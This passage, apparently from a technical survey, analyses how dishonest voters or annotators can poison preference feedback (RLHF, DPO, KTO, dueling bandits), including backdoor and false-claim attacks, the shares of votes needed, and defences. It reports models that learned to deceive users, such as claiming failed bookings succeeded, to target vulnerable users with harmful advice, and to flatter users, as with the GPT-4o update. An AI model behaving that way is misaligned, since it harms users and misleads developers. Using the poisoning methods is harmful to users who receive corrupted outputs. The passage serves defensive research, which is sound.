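The table combines theorems, calculations from theorems, and experiments. The RUCB rows use two arms, and the target arm wins 30% of its duels when feedback is not poisoned. The row for three batches is calculated rather than measured.

| Result | Learner | Attacker's powers | Updates | Count | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | UCB, two arms | Sees each reward and changes it by any amount | 1,000,000 | At most 126 rounds | 0.013% of rounds, nearly all non-target pulls | Learner picks the target in all other rounds |
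| Lyu and colleagues | RUCB | Sees each duel and flips its label | 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.008% of labels, 70% of duels with the rival | Rival drops out |
| Same attack, three equal batches | RUCB | Same | 3 | 4,700 | 7.8% of 60,000 labels, 23.5% of duels with the rival | Rival drops out after the first batch |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | DPO, Llama 2 7B | Edits prompts, flips selected labels, knows the model | 13,300 gradient steps on fixed data | 212 | 0.5% of labels, all triggered ones | Harmfulness rating of 3.4 out of 5 |
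| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | DPO, Mistral 7B | Flips selected labels, knows the model | Gradient steps on fixed data | 10,600 | 25% of labels | Same effect as random labels |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO, 22 models | Edits prompts and preferred responses | 5,000 gradient steps on fixed data | 4,824 | 3% of comparisons, all those the attacker triggered | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
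| Kusaka and colleagues | DPO, Phi-3.5-mini | Sees the dataset and flips labels | Gradient steps on fixed data | 5,600 | 3.5% of labels | Responses 27% longer |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO, 7B | Edits prompts and flips labels | Reward model fitted once, then PPO | 2,127 | 5% of labels, all triggered ones | Backdoor works |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600M to 13B | Adds documents | Gradient steps on a fixed corpus | Nearly constant | Falls as the corpus grows | Backdoor works |

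In the three rows with a share below 1%, the attacker controls at least 70% of the evidence about the target. An attacker who controls all of it can still fail, since Yi-1.5-9B barely changed after 4,824 poisoned comparisons.

The language-model rows all measure static attacks, so they can't show how many labels an attacker would save by revising the plan between rounds.

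## A few dishonest voters in feedback pooled from many people

Alice intercepts every reward before it reaches Bob, but a dishonest annotator or chatbot user controls only their own votes, so honest people may outvote them.

### The share of voters an attacker needs

Suppose the target honestly wins a comparison with probability p, and a share s of the voters always vote for it. Its recorded win rate is then $s + (1-s)\,p$, which exceeds one half if

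$$s > \frac{\tfrac12 - p}{1-p}.$$

The attackers need 29% of the voters if p is 0.30, 9% if it is 0.45 and 2% if it is 0.49. Someone who can flip any label needs to change only 20% of the labels at p = 0.30, because they can leave the target's wins alone. Dishonest voters waste 30% of their votes on comparisons where an honest voter would have chosen the target anyway.

A 50% win rate only ties the target response with its rivals. The table also includes the two win rates shown earlier to raise a one-in-a-million response to at least half of all outputs at β = 0.1. These are 57.4% over five rounds with a moving reference and 79.9% with a fixed one.

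| Honest win rate | Voters needed for 50% | For 57.4% | For 79.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28.6% | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| 0.45 | 9.1% | 22.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.49 | 2.0% | 16.5% | 60.6% |

None of these shares falls as the run gets longer, because honest votes accumulate in proportion to dishonest ones. The number of dishonest votes needed to make the dueling bandit RUCB drop the target's rival still grows with log T. If 40% of voters are dishonest, a target with an honest win rate of 30% has a recorded win rate of 58%. With the same settings as before (α = 1, δ = 0.005), RUCB then drops the rival after about 4,460 duels in a run of a million rounds and 5,970 in a run of a billion. Dishonest voters cast about 1,790 of the votes in the shorter run's duels and 2,390 in the longer run's.

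If only 25% of voters are dishonest, the target's recorded win rate is 47.5%, so the target becomes less likely to be ahead as the run gets longer. Its chance of being ahead by luck is 27% after 100 duels and less than one in a million after 10,000. Attackers can succeed with a logarithmic amount of corruption only if they control more than 29% of the votes.

Attackers need a smaller share of the voters when honest voters are careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several sources for noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. If honest voters prefer the attackers' target 30% of the time but record a fifth of their votes incorrectly, the target gets 38% of their recorded votes, and the attackers need to be 19% of all voters, rather than 29%, to give it a majority.

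The 2% figure is less harmless than it may look. The public hardly minds which response wins a near-tie, but someone promoting one of two similar products has a lot to gain from winning one.

### Attackers who choose the questions

The threshold applies to the votes that affect the target behaviour, which may be a small part of the total. In the earlier example of a round with 20,000 prompts, 1% of responses showed the attacker's behaviour, and 396 pairs contained exactly one such response. At p = 0.30, the attackers need to cast 113 of those 396 votes, or 0.6% of the round's labels. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the attackers must make up 29% of the workforce to receive that many of these pairs. If annotators can pick their own work, one person who does 1% of the labelling can cast all 113 votes, since that share is 200 labels.

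Chatbot users pick their own questions, so attackers can concentrate their votes on one topic. If honest users cast h votes on that topic, attackers need about $h(1-2p)$ votes to match them. A hundred dishonest votes can match 250 honest ones at p = 0.30, 1,000 at p = 0.45 and 5,000 at p = 0.49. If nobody else asks about the topic, h is zero and a single vote is a majority, though one vote may not visibly change the trained model.

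Honest votes on a popular topic increase as the service grows, so attackers need more votes too. An obscure topic may attract no honest votes however large the service becomes, in which case the number of votes attackers need doesn't depend on T, as with a backdoor trigger. Attackers who choose the prompt also avoid the sampling limit, because they can ask for the behaviour instead of waiting for the model to produce it.

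### Voting false claims into a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only choose prompts and give the model's responses a thumbs up or down. The attacker uses prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a normal answer or the attacker's preferred one, then upvotes the preferred one.

Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes directly. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta on 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset, which stood in for feedback from ordinary users. They tried to make the model describe invented animals as real, repeat false financial news and write code that skips a security check. The table shows how often the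 trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker's aim | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Guessing at random between two answers would score 50%, so the 51% result for invented animals means that the model lost a correct belief, but not that it firmly acquired a false one. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animals or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of free answers.

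Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when it strengthens something the model can already do than when it has to overturn existing knowledge.

The attack looks weaker with DPO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They write that the poisoned choice "appears reliably in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning". If the rate before fine-tuning was again 5%, this could mean that the model chose the false answer 11% of the time, that the rate rose by 11 percentage points to 16%, or that it rose by 11% of its earlier value to 5.6%. All three are far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced with the same data. In free answers, the rate with DPO was 5%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary users could plant false claims through iterative DPO.

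### A hundred votes among ten thousand

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in the financial-news attack. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they added 10,000 ordinary examples, so that about 1% of the data was poisoned, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number needed in pretraining was nearly constant.

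Hillel and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the ordinary feedback being about other subjects, so that it hardly counters the false claim. In terms of the voter threshold, the attackers cast 1% of all votes but nearly all the votes on the topic. Honest users also ask a real chatbot many questions about the stock market, and their votes on the answers would count against the attackers. The experiment doesn't show how many honest votes on the topic would stop the attack.

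The attack left the model's general abilities intact. In the experiments on invented animals, scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, stayed around 60%.

These were single training runs on data that Hillel and colleagues assembled in advance, so the attacker never voted again after seeing an updated model. In a live service, an attacker could ask each new version about the invented animal and stop voting once it gave the false answer.

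### Thumbs in the reward for GPT-4o

Companies train deployed models on users' votes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

No attacker was involved in the GPT‑4o update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't attribute the failure to the user ratings alone. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed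 too much focus on short-term feedback.

The weight of a reward signal works much like a share of the vote. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on thumbs-up/down ratings. Training will favour flattery once the ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. An attacker who controlled all the ratings on some topic would still have to outweigh the other signals, so a developer can limit the damage by keeping the weight on ratings low.

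OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decide a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. An A/B test that relies on users' approval can't easily catch a fault that users approve of. It would also probably miss a false claim on a topic that few of the test users asked about.

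By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an attacker would have had few chances to adapt.

### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on users' reactions

Meta had more time to study the problem, over the 15 versions of its chat characters. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. In a small study, two of these predictors largely agreed with the main reward model, which learned from trained annotators. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged them "unsuitable for direct optimization" in online reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

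- Users seldom reward a clarifying question but often reward the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the predictor can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality.
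- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest response.

Honest voters caused all of these errors. The errors are hard to fix by collecting more votes, because every new batch has the same bias.

Training pushed the twelfth version too hard toward a learned reward. A reward model trained on user traffic scored this version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep both below 65%. This should catch broad failures, but an attack on one narrow topic would barely change either win rate.

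Meta still uses two of the predictors, but only as additional scores when it ranks candidate responses for supervised training. To affect that training, a dishonest vote has to change a predictor enough to change which candidate ranks highest.

Meta's data selection would also remove many of an attacker's votes. Meta has too much traffic to train on all of it, so it samples. It also discards prompts that closely resemble one another and limits each character to 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues introduced these rules to keep the data varied, but an attacker who sends hundreds of similar prompts would lose most of them. Sampling also makes total traffic matter again. If a developer keeps one conversation in a hundred, about one of an attacker's hundred votes reaches training, whereas all hundred did in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment.

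Ignoring votes doesn't remove users' influence, because their prompts still enter training. Nie and colleagues found that prompts from the latest model's traffic raised engagement depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions, so developers have good reason to use them. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations. That change was harmless, but it shows that users' text can change a model in ways the reward doesn't measure.

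### When 2% of users are enough

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, over repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO.

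In one of their settings, simulated users discuss personal problems with a therapy chatbot. Some users are "gameable", meaning they reward the chatbot for endorsing a harmful choice, while the others prefer sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

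Two per cent is far below the 29% that attackers need to win a comparison when honest voters prefer their target 30% of the time. But that threshold applies separately to each kind of conversation the model can tell apart. Although gameable users are a small minority overall, they cast nearly all the votes in conversations that look like theirs. The model can satisfy both these users and the majority, so the majority's votes don't protect them.

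As in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, unrelated data gave little protection. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety comparisons into every round, up to 75% of the training data, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The models did score better on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

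Filtering out conversations that a second language model judged harmful helped more, but sometimes the model learned a different harmful behavior. In a booking task, the model trained without the filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

The safety-trained model almost never behaved harmfully in the therapy setting at first, and Williams and colleagues relied on random sampling to find the behaviours that users rewarded. Harmful behaviours still emerged within a few rounds, so the low starting rate didn't protect the model for long.

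The gameable users were simulated, and they weren't attackers. But Williams and colleagues point out that users could deliberately train a model to misbehave with people who share their profile. That would suit an attacker who wants to harm a particular group, but not one who wants to change what everyone sees.

Paid annotators are harder to single out, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. For the same reason, a dishonest annotator's votes usually mix with honest votes on similar prompts, and the 29% threshold applies in full. An exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as in some of Meta's labelling, because what they write may identify them.

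### What more voters can fix

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* works out how much a learner gains from having several sources of feedback. In each of K episodes, M sources all label the same comparison. A source may differ from an ideal labeller, but the differences in its preference probabilities can add up to at most ω over the whole run. Leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the problem, and assuming that the learner knows how its environment works, the best achievable regret is of order

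$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega.$$

The first term comes from random noise. Over a million episodes, going from one source to 100 reduces it from 1,000 to 100. The second term comes from bias, and more sources don't reduce it. If 10% of voters always vote for a target that wins 30% of honest votes, its recorded win rate settles at 37%, however many voters there are.

A persistent dishonest voter exceeds any small budget ω. At p = 0.30, someone who always votes for the target differs from an honest voter by 0.7 on every comparison that involves the target. If half of all comparisons involve it, the differences add up to 350,000 over a million episodes, and the total grows linearly with K. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every set of sources whose budget grows linearly with K.

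That result is too pessimistic when only one source is dishonest. The budget limits each source separately, so one dishonest source among 100 raises ω as much as 100 dishonest sources would. The impossibility proof relies on the case where all the sources are corrupted together. Suppose one response truly beats the reference 60% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, but every source votes at random on both. No learner can tell the two apart, so it picks the worse one half the time. If only one source in 100 is dishonest, the other 99 sources' votes still show which response is better, and at p = 0.30 the pooled record moves only from 30% to 30.7%.

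The gain from extra sources also requires M votes on the same comparison. Two chatbot users rarely judge the same response, so a service with millions of voters may still have only one vote per comparison.

### Weighting the voters

The algorithm in the same paper weights comparisons, much as RCDB does, and gives all M labels on a comparison the same weight. So it can reduce the influence of a doubtful comparison but cannot single out a dishonest labeller. Other methods weight the labellers themselves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions an online method by Hao and Duan that combines labellers in a weighted average.

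With such weights, the threshold applies to the weighted share of the votes. If 30% of voters are dishonest and the developer halves their weight, their share falls to 18%, which is below the threshold at p = 0.30. It is hard to work out whose weight to halve. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that preference data have no true label to check people against, so a developer has to look at how often people agree with one another.

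Suppose an honest person relabels all 200 of an annotator's comparisons, and two honest people agree on 70% of ordinary pairs. A dishonest annotator always votes for the target and votes honestly on all other pairs. On pairs where honest people choose the target 30% of the time, two honest people agree 58% of the time, but an honest person and the dishonest annotator agree only 30% of the time.

| Annotator's 200 comparisons | Agreement if honest | Agreement if dishonest |
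|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random, 4 involve the target | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Chosen by the annotator, 113 involve the target | 63.2% | 47.4% |

Comparing how often annotators agree with each other cannot detect a dishonest annotator with a random queue, but that annotator also has little influence. One who chooses enough relevant pairs to reverse the result is easy to detect, unless the result is nearly tied. At p = 0.49, eight votes on the 396 relevant pairs are enough to reverse it, and the dishonest annotator agrees with honest colleagues 49% of the time on those pairs, compared with 50% for an honest one. The check also needs a record of each person's votes, which a chatbot user can escape by opening a new account.

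Keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees can make matters worse. Suppose three people label each pair and one of them always votes for the target, perhaps because a dishonest contractor supplies one member of every panel. At p = 0.30, the target wins 53% of the individual votes and 51% of the majority decisions. If the developer keeps only unanimous decisions, the target wins all of them, because the dishonest member's vote prevents any unanimous decision against it. The developer then keeps only the 9% of pairs on which both honest members preferred the target.

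Nie and colleagues, who were not studying attacks, found that training a reward model on unanimous labels worked about as well as training it on one randomly chosen label per pair. On test pairs where three annotators had agreed, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, compared with 66.8% for an untrained model. Unanimous labels were much more useful for testing. On test pairs with only one label each, the trained models scored between 58.9% and 60.2%, almost the same as the untrained model's 59.0%. A test that can't show the effect of the whole training set is unlikely to reveal the effect of a few dishonest voters.

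Removing suspicious voters changes the result even when nobody is dishonest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many such answers reflect no settled opinion, so the filtered result may be the better one. But a developer who uses a filter like this against attackers also excludes honest people whose answers are inconsistent.
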